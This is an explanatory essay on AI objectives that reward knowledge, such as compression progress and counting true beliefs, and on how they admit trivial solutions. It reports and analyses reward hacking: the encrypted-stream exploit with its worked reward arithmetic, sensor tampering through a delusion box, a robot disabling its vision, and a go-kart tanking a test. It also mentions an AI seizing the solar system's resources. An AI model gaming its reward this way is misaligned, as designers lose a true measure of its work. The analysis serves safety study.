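# Trivial solutions to objectives that reward knowledge, and whether rewarding understanding avoids them

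## What it means to give a machine knowledge as its goal

Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed, in several forms, machines whose goal is knowledge. Such a machine scores higher the more it learns, stores or compresses. Knowledge has to be turned into a number before a machine can pursue it, and that number can often go up in ways that teach nobody anything, so a machine that pursues the goal well may not do the science we might hope for.

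Knowledge is an attractive goal to give a machine, partly because a machine that only learns sounds harmless compared with one that trades shares or fights wars. The goal also seems to lead to science without anyone having to specify what science is. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) presents science and art as by-products of a drive to find data that compress in new ways. The goal can also be written as a formula. Most goals need a person to decide what counts as success, but the agent proposed in Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* needs no teacher and simply explores its world as well as possible. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that implements several such agents in software, treats knowledge as an objective quantity once the designer has fixed which hypotheses the agent considers and their initial probabilities. This condition is important because the choice of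 hypotheses determines what there is to know.

Researchers are still pursuing the idea. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call choosing what to learn from next a bottleneck on the way to self-improving systems, and they propose choosing by expected progress in compression. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses the reduction of uncertainty about an answer to motivate a training reward for language-model agents that look things up.

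### Objectives, rewards and maximisers

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large as possible. Researchers who study idealised agents often call it a utility function, and when the system receives it step by step, it is usually called reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward.

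*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent walks around a small grid pushing rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number that reaches the agent. The two are easy to match in this example, but matching them is much harder when the goal is knowledge, because there is no agreed formula for the intended reward.

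Much of the theory concerns an agent that maximises perfectly. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, build theirs on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that gives some probability to every computable environment and more to the simpler ones. After a history h of actions and observations, the agent works out for each possible action a

value(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · value(h, a, o)

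The symbol o ranges over the possible next observations, and ρ is the probability the agent gives to each. The value of the longer history on the right is its own utility, weighted by how far in the future it lies, plus the value of the best action available from there. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. No real computer can carry this out in full. Ring and Orseau use it anyway because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so it is useful for seeing what an objective rewards when an agent pursues it as well as possible.

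The four agents compared are a reinforcement learner, a goal seeker, a predictor and a knowledge seeker. They all run the same procedure and differ only in their utility function and in the function that weights utility over time. The designer's purpose can enter the calculation only through these two functions.

### Measuring information in bits

Proposals for a knowledge objective mostly draw on two ways of counting information. One is Claude Shannon's theory, which deals with sources of data. An outcome of probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, and the entropy of the source is the average over its outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes entropy as a measure of randomness. A screen of static carries more information in Shannon's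 sense than a film of the same length, which is easy to forget when people use "information" and "knowledge" interchangeably.

Mutual information comes closer to the everyday idea of knowing about something. It measures how much learning one thing, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X, and is written H(X) − H(X | Y), where H is entropy. Before a fair die lands, the uncertainty about the result is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Learning that the number is even leaves three possibilities and about 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the roll and its parity is exactly 1 bit.

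Mutual information does not measure how important the information is. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about empowerment, which measures an agent's influence as the largest possible mutual information between its actions and the future state of the world. If the agent has one button that cuts the power to a million homes, pressing or not pressing it counts for at most one bit. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, empowerment reaches its maximum, although the agent's impact may be slight. A score for knowledge based on mutual information would likewise count one bit about whether a vaccine works the same as one bit about a coin toss.

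The other way of counting, Kolmogorov complexity, applies to single pieces of data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Most of what the program has to specify is the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. The digits of π look patternless but also come from a short program. The results of ten thousand fair coin tosses, however, almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity more than ten bits below its length.

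Changing the programming language shifts all these figures by at most a fixed constant. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and use the size of the output as an estimate.

An objective for a real machine therefore has to use a description length that the machine can find. A description length is the number of bits needed to write down the data, including the program that reproduces it. A common version adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data given that model. For ten thousand tosses of the nine-in-ten coin, the model is "heads 90% of the time", which takes a few bits, and the tosses then take about 4,700 bits instead of 10,000.

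### Why compression looks like explanation

Schmidhuber connects short descriptions to science with the example of gravity. To store a long video of falling apples without a theory, a machine has to record the position of every apple in every frame. With Newton's law, it can store the law once and then, for each apple, only a starting point, a starting time and any small corrections to the law's predictions. The saving grows with the number of apples.

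A law that predicts the next frame also compresses the data, because it gives that frame a high probability, and a probable event needs only a short code. Schmidhuber also considers the compressed record an explanation of the data, because it isolates the regularity on which the rest depends. Newton's law leaves some deviations unexplained, and Einstein's general relativity accounts compactly for many of them, which shortens the record further. In his view, physicists have always looked for programs that compress their observations better than the best program so far. He proposes rewarding a machine for doing the same, in proportion to the bits it saves.

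This is a persuasive account of what good theories do, since a law that covers many cases shortens their description. But rewarding saved bits relies on the converse, that whatever shortens the description is worth having as an explanation, and the example of gravity doesn't support that.

### Data that only looks random

Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on how long the shortest program may run or how long it may take to find. Real machines face both limits. A bounded observer is an agent with limited computing time, and some perfectly regular data looks random to it. For example, a page of π starting at the millionth digit looks random to most people.

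The pseudorandom generator, from cryptography, is a much stronger example. It is a short program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than negligible success. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a widely used machine-learning library uses to make its random numbers. It encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that they do.

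Suppose the seed is 128 bits long and the output is a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is then at most 128 bits, because only the seed is random, and its Kolmogorov complexity is not much more than 128 plus the length of the generator. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed until one fitted. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all of the million bits count as unpredictable for an observer who lacks the seed and has to finish in reasonable time. Once that observer learns the seed, the description of the output shrinks to almost nothing, even though the data haven't changed and the observer has learned nothing about the world except the seed. The best-known exploit of a knowledge objective uses this drop in description length. A machine has data encrypted and then revealed to it so that it can compress the data.

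### Degenerate solutions, and two faults that resemble them

A degenerate solution scores high on an objective but has none of the value the designer wanted the objective to capture. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designer wants it to explore and so rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns that its best policy is to drive in circles, moving forward and avoiding obstacles without exploring anything.

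Discussions of badly chosen goals often confuse this fault with two others, each of which needs a different remedy. A machine with a telescope might, for example, be rewarded for each bit it learns about the sky.

The machine could satisfy its goal trivially by recording the exact flicker of every pixel in one dark patch of sky, night after night. Each reading would be accurate and new, but useless to astronomers. The fault is in what is counted, not in the instruments or the counting, so fixing it requires a different measure. Rewarding understanding instead of knowledge is one attempt at this.

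The machine would be tampering if it hung a screen in front of the lens or overwrote the counter. The score would then be false even by the designer's own formula. A tampered score is also worthless, so it fits the definition of a degenerate solution, but a better formula would not help if the machine could still reach the counter. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both tampering and gaming the formula, and their examples include a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no more mess. Everitt and colleagues separate the two. Their term "reward tampering" covers interference with the reward function or with the information that feeds it, but not merely gaming the function.

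In theory, the goal of knowledge gives an agent unusually little reason to tamper with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program as it likes. The reinforcement learner sets the box to show the maximum reward forever. The goal seeker has it display the shortest series of observations that would count as success, and the predictor has it display something easy to predict. The knowledge seeker gains only from observations that rule out possible environments, and a display it programmed itself leaves it as uncertain as before about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible knowledge seeker would not keep using the box. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an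 agent can fake a reward through manipulation but can't fake knowledge that way.

The result is useful, although it rests on informal arguments about an agent that nobody can build. It also does not rule out trivial solutions, because an agent may reject every false reading and still spend its time on true readings that are of no use to anyone.

The remaining fault is that the machine achieves its goal but damages other things people value. In this case, the telescope machine maps the galaxies that astronomers most want mapped, but takes a city's electricity to do it. Amodei and colleagues illustrate such side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its objective includes moving the box but not protecting the vase. An objective that rewards only knowledge likewise leaves out everything else people value. Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity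 into machines, but openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing material. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The proof did not require ruinous means, but this is weak evidence about how a machine with knowledge as its only goal would behave. Alpöge and Claude had only one theorem to prove, whereas such a machine, after proving one, would still have reason to take more computers and start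 on the next.

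## Rewarding better compression, and the encrypted stream that defeats it

The encryption trick defeats Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, which is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a better way to compress data it has already seen. This reward is better designed than a plain reward for new information, and some obvious ways to cheat it earn nothing.

### How the reward works

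Schmidhuber's agent keeps the entire raw record of its actions, observations and rewards, because any part of it might turn out to contain a regularity. To show that this is feasible, he estimates how much a human brain could store. With 10¹⁰ neurons, 10⁴ synapses per neuron, 6 bits per synapse and half the brain set aside for storage, it could hold about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. Over a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds, that is enough to store about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

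The agent also has a compressor, which reproduces the whole history from a shorter description, and a learning algorithm that looks for better compressors. When the learning algorithm finds one, the agent receives

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the cost of using a given compressor on a given history. In the simplest version, it is the description length of the record. Schmidhuber also offers a version that charges for running time:

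C = length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program takes)

Under this second cost, halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

Suppose a robot watches a flashing lamp and has stored a million on-or-off readings, at one bit each, without noticing any pattern. Its learning algorithm then discovers that the lamp repeats a cycle of 40 readings. The new compressor needs perhaps 200 bits to store one cycle, an instruction to repeat it and the number of repetitions. The robot is rewarded for the bits it saves, about 999,800. Watching the lamp for longer earns it almost nothing, because the compressor can already store the next million readings in very few bits.

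This agent runs two processes in parallel. The controller chooses an action, records what happens, checks for a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The compression process copies the history and measures how well the current compressor performs on it. It then searches for a better compressor, tests that one on the same copy, and gives the controller a reward equal to the improvement, before repeating the process with a longer copy. These steps can be slow, so a reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible, and the controller has to work out which action that was.

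The old and new compressors should be compared on the same history. If the agent compared the old compressor's compressed size for the earlier history with the new compressor's for the current, longer one, every new observation would count against it, and it could raise its score by blocking its sensors. When both compressors are run on the same history, new observations add to both sizes.

The same subtraction takes care of data that is too simple or too random. A robot in a dark room sees the same black image in every frame. Its compressor learns this within moments, after which there is nothing left to save. In front of a screen of white noise, every frame costs its full length, but no compressor ever shortens it. The two costs are large and equal, so the reward is again zero. (Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, paid for errors in prediction and would have kept the robot at the screen.)

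### The most an agent can earn

The rewards over a whole life add up to a simple total. Schmidhuber's paper does not give this sum, but it follows from the formula. Each observation adds some bits to the cost of the history when it arrives, and each improvement in the compressor removes some bits and pays them out. Therefore

total reward = bits that all observations cost on arrival − bits that the whole history costs at the end

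If the compressor can always store new data unchanged, each observation initially takes up no more than its own length. The total reward therefore cannot exceed the number of bits that enter the history, which is 3 × 10¹⁴ for Schmidhuber's human-sized stream. To reach this limit, an agent needs data that looks completely random when it arrives but can later be compressed to almost nothing.

By contrast, much of what a camera records of ordinary experience is predictable, because each frame resembles the one before, and much of the rest is sensor noise that never becomes easier to compress.

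Even discovering Newton's law rewards the agent only once, for the falling apples it had already recorded. It can then compress the record of any new apple well immediately, so it has little more to gain from apples. The more widely a law applies, the less reward remains in that kind of data after the agent discovers it. If each stretch of data instead follows its own unrelated regularity, the agent can be rewarded again and again, which is awkward for a reward that is supposed to produce science.

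### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber presented the idea on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In the talk's title, he described it as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, reported on the talk live. Schmidhuber told the audience that the change in the number of bits matters, not the number itself. He compared the robot in its dark room with one that hears music and so has something to compress. He also mentioned caricaturists, including one who he said could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The journal's reporter doubted that most creativity consists of stripping things down, arguing that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting in full, not the equations that might lie behind it.

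Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more damaging objection from the audience. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Schmidhuber had proposed the gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Schmidhuber expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that it would instead build devices that generate secret keys, encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the keys. He retold the story in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In that version, a long stream that looked random shrinks to a row of all 1s when the key appears.

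Arbital treats the exchange as a standard case of an unforeseen maximum, an option that scores higher than any the designer thought of but is much worse by the designer's own standard.

Both accounts of the exchange come from the critic's side, since Yudkowsky also wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment. The live report mentions no claim about morality. Schmidhuber's paper more modestly recommends curiosity for agents with limited computing power in worlds where other rewards are rare, and it allows the designer to add the curiosity reward to an external reward for useful tasks. It is hard to know how strongly he put the claim during the exchange. Still, the objection concerns the formula, and an external reward helps only if it is large enough to compete with the reward from the encrypted stream.

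### A billion zeros

A device could write out a billion zeros, encrypt them under a 256-bit key and send the result to the agent. Without the key, the result looks like a billion coin tosses, so the agent can do no better than store it unchanged, which takes a billion bits.

Then the device reveals the key. The agent now needs to store only the key, the number of zeros (about 30 bits) and a few instructions, roughly 300 bits in all, so the reward is about 999,999,700. In the first round it also needs the decryption program, which adds some thousands of bits, but it can reuse the program in every later round.

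The agent has learned only the 256-bit key about the world, so it has received nearly four million bits of credit for each bit it learned. Schmidhuber uses the word "discovery" only for unusually large breakthroughs in compression, and learning any one of these keys would count as a major discovery by that standard.

The device can then choose a fresh key and start again. At Schmidhuber's 100,000 bits per second, a billion bits take less than three hours to arrive, which leaves time for about 300,000 rounds in a human lifetime. Each round leaves only about 300 bits in the final record, so the agent's total falls short of the ceiling by less than one part in a million. Yudkowsky's answer was a remark from the floor, but this arithmetic supports it, because no other use of the agent's senses could earn noticeably more. A machine would not be limited to the speed of human senses, and an ordinary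 computer can encrypt a billion bits in under a second.

The reward depends on the zeros as well as the key. The agent earns the most when the message contains no information, because it then has nothing to store once the key arrives. If the device encrypted a library of books instead, and the text compressed to a fifth of its size, the agent would still have to store that fifth and would earn only about 800 million bits.

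The key has to come from outside the agent's memory. If the agent chose the key itself, its stored history would include that choice. A good compressor would find the key there and compress the stream to only a few hundred bits from the beginning, leaving no later gain to reward. The agent could restore the gain by forgetting the key, but it has to store everything. This is why, in Arbital's version, external objects generate the secrets internally. A device can take its key from the random motion of electrons in a circuit, for example. The agent can design the device, know the cipher and know that the message is all zeros without losing any reward, as long as it learns the key only after the stream has arrived. An agent with a weaker compressor might not need an outside source, because the compressor could overlook a key in the agent's records for some time.

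None of this is tampering, because the sensors and the counter both report correctly.

A rule against data that the agent has made itself would stop the device, but it would also exclude art and experiments. Schmidhuber wants the agent to create regularities as well as find them, because otherwise the theory could not cover artists. Experimenters make their own data too, for example when they build a particle accelerator and record what comes out of it. A narrower rule against encryption would achieve little, because a video game that generates its landscapes from a short hidden number could serve the same purpose.

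### How much depends on the cost of computing time

In the same year, Steve Rayhawk made a closely related objection. Looks (2010) reports it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and works out when it succeeds. Rayhawk's agent uses a pseudorandom generator with an n-bit seed to produce a sequence 2ⁿ bits long. The agent does not know the seed at first but can look it up. Before looking it up, the agent needs about 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence. Afterwards, it needs about n bits for the seed, plus a generator program of fixed length. With n = 30, the storage needed falls from about 1.07 billion bits to 30 bits plus the program. The gain grows without limit as n increases, though most people would find the sequence very dull.

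Looks points out that the gain depends on how the agent penalizes running time and on which compression programs it can find.

Suppose first that running time doesn't matter and the agent can use almost any program that is certain to finish. It can then compress the sequence without seeing the seed, by storing roughly the first n bits and a program that tries all 2ⁿ seeds until one reproduces those bits. The program then runs the generator from that seed and prints the rest of the sequence. This description is about n bits long, the same as one containing the seed. Looking up the seed therefore doesn't shorten the description, so the agent has no reason to set up the trick.

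Now suppose the agent uses Schmidhuber's second cost, length plus the logarithm of running time. The search takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, because there are 2ⁿ seeds and it takes about n steps to check each one against the stored opening. The logarithm of this is n + log₂ n. A program that already contains the seed still needs about 2ⁿ steps to print the sequence, and the logarithm of that is n. Both programs are about n bits long, so the costs are

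without the seed: n + n + log₂ n

with the seed: n + n

The saving is log₂ n, or about 5 bits when n is 30. (Looks gives the two costs as n + log n and n, which leaves out one n on each side and does not affect the difference.)

But Rayhawk's sequence is unusually easy to search because it is so long. An agent that can read 2ⁿ bits can try every seed in only about n times as many steps. The billion zeros are a harder case, since a billion is vastly smaller than 2²⁵⁶. Looks does not cover sequences much shorter than 2ⁿ, so the calculation below is new, though it assumes the same number of search steps.

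Let the stream be m bits long, where m is much smaller than 2ⁿ but at least a few times n. The search program costs 2n + log₂ n, as before. The program with the seed is n bits long but needs only about m steps, so it costs n + log₂ m. The difference is

saving = n + log₂ n − log₂ m

For a 256-bit key and a billion zeros, this gives 256 + 8 − 30, or 234 bits. If m is 2ⁿ, the formula gives log₂ n, the same as Looks's figure.

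Penalizing time in this way reduces the reward for one round from a billion bits to slightly less than the length of the key, which is close to what the agent has really learned. But the agent can still repeat the trick with fresh keys, and short streams now bring slightly more reward than long ones, so it would build a device that changes its key more often. A stream of 1,000 bits brings a reward of about 254 bits. This reward declines slowly as the history grows, because even a program that contains all the keys needs time to print the whole history. After 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, it is down to about 216 bits per round. At 100,000 bits per second, about 80 short rounds fit into each second, so the agent would still gain some 17,000 bits of reward per second, about a sixth of the rate at which data comes in.

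These small savings assume that the agent can run the search program, which no real agent can do with a 256-bit key. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Schmidhuber's procedure also has to measure the old compressor's performance on the history before it gives any reward, and with the search program that would take far too long. A real agent therefore stores the encrypted stream unchanged, however heavily the formula penalizes running time, and receives the full billion-bit reward when the key appears.

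Looks draws the same distinction. The behaviour will not occur when running time does not matter, but Schmidhuber designed compression progress for agents with limited computing power. The objective resists the trick in agents with unlimited computing power, but Schmidhuber says that such agents would not need curiosity built in, because they would discover for themselves whether it was useful.

An agent can also be too limited to exploit an encrypted stream. Schmidhuber notes that a simple statistical learner cannot predict the digits of π better than chance. A compressor that simple would gain nothing from a key, because it could not run the cipher. His early curious agents, which used neural networks to predict their next input, would probably have gained nothing either. Their good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about agents that write and run programs, because those agents can routinely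 decrypt a stream with a known key.

### Weighting data by importance

Looks suggests weighted compression progress, in which the designer gives each kind of data an importance in advance and the agent receives credit for saved bits in proportion to it. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while images of human faces and the knowledge in books would have more. Looks admits that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. It also seems closer to how people behave, since they care far more about faces and personal relationships than about most other data. Looks argues that even music and mathematics come from bodily experience, and that this is what makes such data worth compressing.

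The weights would stop the plain version of the trick. But the designer would have to choose them using human values, and much of the appeal of compression progress was that nobody had to specify what was worth knowing. The designer would also have to weight data that nobody yet knows how to interpret. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed a small smudge on the paper record of a radio telescope. It looked like interference but turned out to come from the first known pulsar, and a designer setting weights in 1966 would have had no reason to favour marks like it.

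The designer must also decide when to apply the weights. If they depend on how data looks when it arrives, an agent that deciphers an unknown script gets no credit, because the script looked like meaningless marks. If they depend on what the data turns out to contain, the device can encrypt a million copies of one photograph of a face. Once the key arrives, the agent stores one photograph and a number, and it earns nearly the full saving at the weight for faces. The designer could add a rule against repeated photographs, but then a short program could vary the face slightly each time. Weighting is probably a useful patch for an agent with few options, but for a more capable agent, the designer mostly has to find good weights instead of a good formula.

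Looks's other qualification concerns human pleasure and how people value future rewards. In standard theory, an agent values a reward r that is t steps away at rγᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals come closer to r/(1 + t), a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Offered 6 units now or 10 units in two steps, such an agent takes the 6, because the 10 are worth only 3.3 to it. If both rewards are ten steps further away, it prefers the 10, but switches to the 6 as they come closer. Looks infers that people spoil their own pleasures by consuming them too fast, and so do best with experiences that limit the pace, such as a painting that they can take in only gradually.

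This may well improve the theory as an account of art, but it doesn't rule out the encrypted stream, because an impatient agent would still want the keys and would only prefer to get them sooner.

The encrypted stream is a much weaker objection to Schmidhuber's account of human taste than to the proposal for machines. Hardly anyone would enjoy receiving a key that decrypts a stream into a billion zeros, but the theory doesn't predict that they would. It measures progress by the observer's own compressor, and a human brain cannot run a modern cipher, so the stream still looks meaningless to someone who has read the key. A computer can use the key to compress the stream, so the proposal would reward it for doing so.

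### Whether compression keeps some value

A defender could accept everything so far and still hold that compressing what we observe is worthwhile in itself. On this view, the encrypted stream shows only that an agent should not pursue compression alone. Many good things become bad when somebody maximises them, but that doesn't make them worthless.

This reply is reasonable as far as it goes. Yudkowsky objected to making compression progress the whole of an AI's utility function, which leaves open whether compression is one valuable thing among several. But dropping the word "maximise" is not enough to save the defender's position. If every saved bit has some fixed value, however small, then enough rounds with the device are worth more than the discovery of gravity. To avoid this, the defender has to say that some saved bits are worth far less than others, or nothing. Value then depends on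 something other than the number of bits saved, which is the only quantity in the formula.

The reply is more convincing when compression progress is used as a practical guide. A robot choosing among twenty experiments in a laboratory cannot build an encrypting device, and the experiment that most improves its compression may well be the one that teaches it most. Whether this stays true depends on how much freedom the agent has to make its own data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber still defend expected compression progress as a guide to what to learn next, and they have in mind systems that generate their own training material without human filtering.

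## Counting stored information or true beliefs

Compression progress rewards a machine for changes in how well it describes its data. A simpler objective would count the bits of information the machine stores, or the true beliefs it has, at a given moment. The machine would gain nothing extra by hiding data and revealing it later, but it could raise the count in easier ways.

### Flint's search for a definition

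*The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of six posts, asks what it means, in physical terms, for knowledge to build up somewhere. Suppose somebody claims that knowledge is building up in one region of a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Flint wanted a way to test this claim without assuming in advance which things in the container are agents or computers. He was concerned with safety. If a robot vacuum cleaner had worked out human psychology, he would want to know even if it never acted on that knowledge, and he would want to find out by looking inside it, since a deceptive machine's answers would be unreliable.

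A knowledge objective needs the same kind of test, and a flaw in the objective does more harm. If a measure of knowledge counts rocks as knowledgeable, a machine that maximises it would make rocks, whereas a detector that uses it would only give a false alarm.

Flint first tried defining the accumulation of knowledge as a region coming to resemble its surroundings, as a paper chart does while a ship's crew draws the coast. But if the crew stores the chart as a computer file, the charges in the memory chips look nothing like a coastline, although the file holds the same information. A machine that maximised resemblance would do best by building a full-size replica of its surroundings.

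Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a record looks like the thing it records. If the container is set up many times with an object in a different place each time, and a computer finds the object with a camera and stores its position, the state of the memory varies with the object's position. The two therefore share information however the computer encodes it. But light from the object also falls on the computer's case, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the case shares information with the object too. A rock in orbit likewise accumulates information about the Earth from the light that constantly strikes it, yet Flint does not accept that the rock knows anything about human affairs.

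The rock may hold less than this suggests, because other random influences can completely hide a signal. If somebody tosses a coin for each bit of a message and flips the bit on heads, the result has no mutual information with the message. But even without noise, the measure gives every object, including a rock, a perfect score for self-knowledge, because the mutual information between any object and itself always equals the object's entropy. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit has surely learned something, but its score was already perfect before it did so.

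Flint then tried counting only what a region stores digitally. He calls a grouping of physical states a digital abstraction layer if the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory, a vast number of arrangements of electrons count as a 1, and a programmer can predict what the computer will do next from the 1s and 0s alone. DNA is similar, with four groups (the bases A, C, G and T), so each position stores two bits.

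This definition rules out the rock, because stray marks on it form no such layer. But a computer that only records everything its camera picks up still counts as having knowledge, and at least as much as a computer that turns the same pictures into a model of the room. Flint finds it strange that replacing the pictures with the model should always count as a loss of knowledge.

### A recording and a theory

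A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. A weight hangs from a spring, which is one of eight equally likely types. A camera takes 1,000 pictures. Each picture shows how far the spring has stretched, which is enough to identify its type. It also shows whether a speck of dust is in the left or right half of the frame, and this is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The recording's mutual information with what happened in the room is

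log₂ 8 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,003 bits

A scientist who watches the same scene works out the type of spring and writes it in a notebook. This entry counts for 3 bits, and without the dust, the recording would too. But anyone who reads the notebook can immediately calculate how far the spring will stretch under a different weight, while someone with only the recording first has to work out the type of spring.

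More analysis cannot raise the scientist's score. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that nothing calculated from a recording can share more information with the room than the recording does. Analysis lowers the score whenever the scientist throws away detail such as the dust.

The law that relates weight to stretch adds nothing to the score, because mutual information depends on what varies between runs and the law is the same in all of them. A designer could include runs with different laws, but picking the right law from a thousand equally likely candidates would still add only about 10 bits, the same as ten pictures of the dust.

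A machine that maximised this measure would collect storage and fill it with unpredictable detail, because anything it could predict from what it already held would add nothing. It could do this without observing the natural world, by filling two disks with the same random bits from a noisy circuit, keeping one and leaving the other outside. The disk it kept would then share as much information with its surroundings as a disk of that size can, which is 8 trillion bits for a one-terabyte disk. Counting only digital storage would not prevent this, because both disks are digital.

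Someone could accept all this and still call the rock knowledgeable. A reader who commented on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) argued that the information is there for anyone who examines the rock closely enough. Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready to act on. He would worry less about a robot that had stored videos of people than about one that had a working model of how people think, even if somebody could derive the model from the videos. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "knowledge". It matters less when choosing an objective, because nobody who wanted a machine to do science would be satisfied with two disks of noise.

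### Knowledge that shows in action

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore looked for knowledge in what a system does. In one of his examples, a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has power for only one attempt. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it collects radio signals and settles on an estimate of the satellite's position, it becomes more likely to succeed if the estimate is right and more likely to fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Flint treats this growing dependence on the actual state of the world as a mark of knowledge.

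He turns the idea into a test he calls kidnapping. A go-kart with a camera approaches a right-hand turn and prepares for it, and at the last moment the tester swaps the turn for a left-hand one. The go-kart now does worse than if it had approached a left-hand turn from the start, and the shortfall measures what it had learned. A cruder go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. It behaves the same way with or without the swap, so it scores zero, even if somebody adds a hard drive that records all its sensor data. Unlike the earlier tests, this one ranks a system that plans above one that only records.

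Flint rejects the test that something counts as knowledge only if an action depends on it. His example is a ship that sinks after its crew has accurately charted a coastline but before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so by this test the crew had learned nothing. Charlie Steiner replied in a comment that we call the chart knowledge because we expect somebody to be able to read it. If so, we cannot tell from a physical description of the chart alone whether it holds knowledge, because that also depends on who is around to read it.

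The test has a worse fault when used as an objective. The score is a shortfall in performance after the swap, so a go-kart can raise it by performing terribly then. It could record which way the turn goes, drive well while the turn stays the same, and switch off its engine for good if the turn changes. It would get about the highest score the test allows by learning only one bit.

Flint ended the series without a definition that satisfied him. He concluded that knowledge requires information but that information is not enough, because almost everything carries detailed traces of its surroundings. He suspected that the difference has to do with whether an agent can use the information to pursue goals. In a comment on the opening post, Flint asked what gives a description of the laws of physics a power over the world that a random string lacks, when both may be highly complex. Counting bits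 cannot explain this difference, because a random string can have as many bits as the description.

### Counting truths

Flint also read the philosophical literature on defining knowledge and found it too concerned with the meaning of words. Philosophers have a separate debate about what inquiry aims at, which is closer to the problem of choosing an objective. They speak of epistemic value, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, belongs to cognitive successes such as true beliefs, knowledge and understanding. William Alston, whom Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes, once roughly described the aim as maximising truth and minimising falsity in a large body of beliefs. The simplest way to turn this into an objective is

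score = number of true beliefs − c × number of false beliefs

where c is the penalty for an error.

A machine rewarded for each true belief could spend its time on addition. An ordinary computer can add a billion pairs of numbers per second with almost no mistakes, and each sum gives it another true belief. A new hypothesis in physics adds only one belief and may be false, so a higher penalty for errors would favor addition even more.

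The machine doesn't need new facts either. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, points out that anyone can make new truths by joining old ones with "and". Thirty true beliefs can be combined into more than a billion. Joining a true belief to any other statement with "or" also gives a truth, even if the other statement is false, so one true belief can produce endless others.

Philosophers have used such examples to argue that inquiry cannot aim at truth alone. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) collects several. Michael DePaul compares a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. Alston remarks that if we only wanted more truths, we could do no better than to memorise telephone directories, and Dennis Whitcomb mentions the number of grains of sand on the nearest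 beach. Grimm reports examples from Alvin Goldman, including the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, and the swimmer who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics. Citing Ernest Sosa, Grimm also asks why we don't count the motes of dust on a desk.

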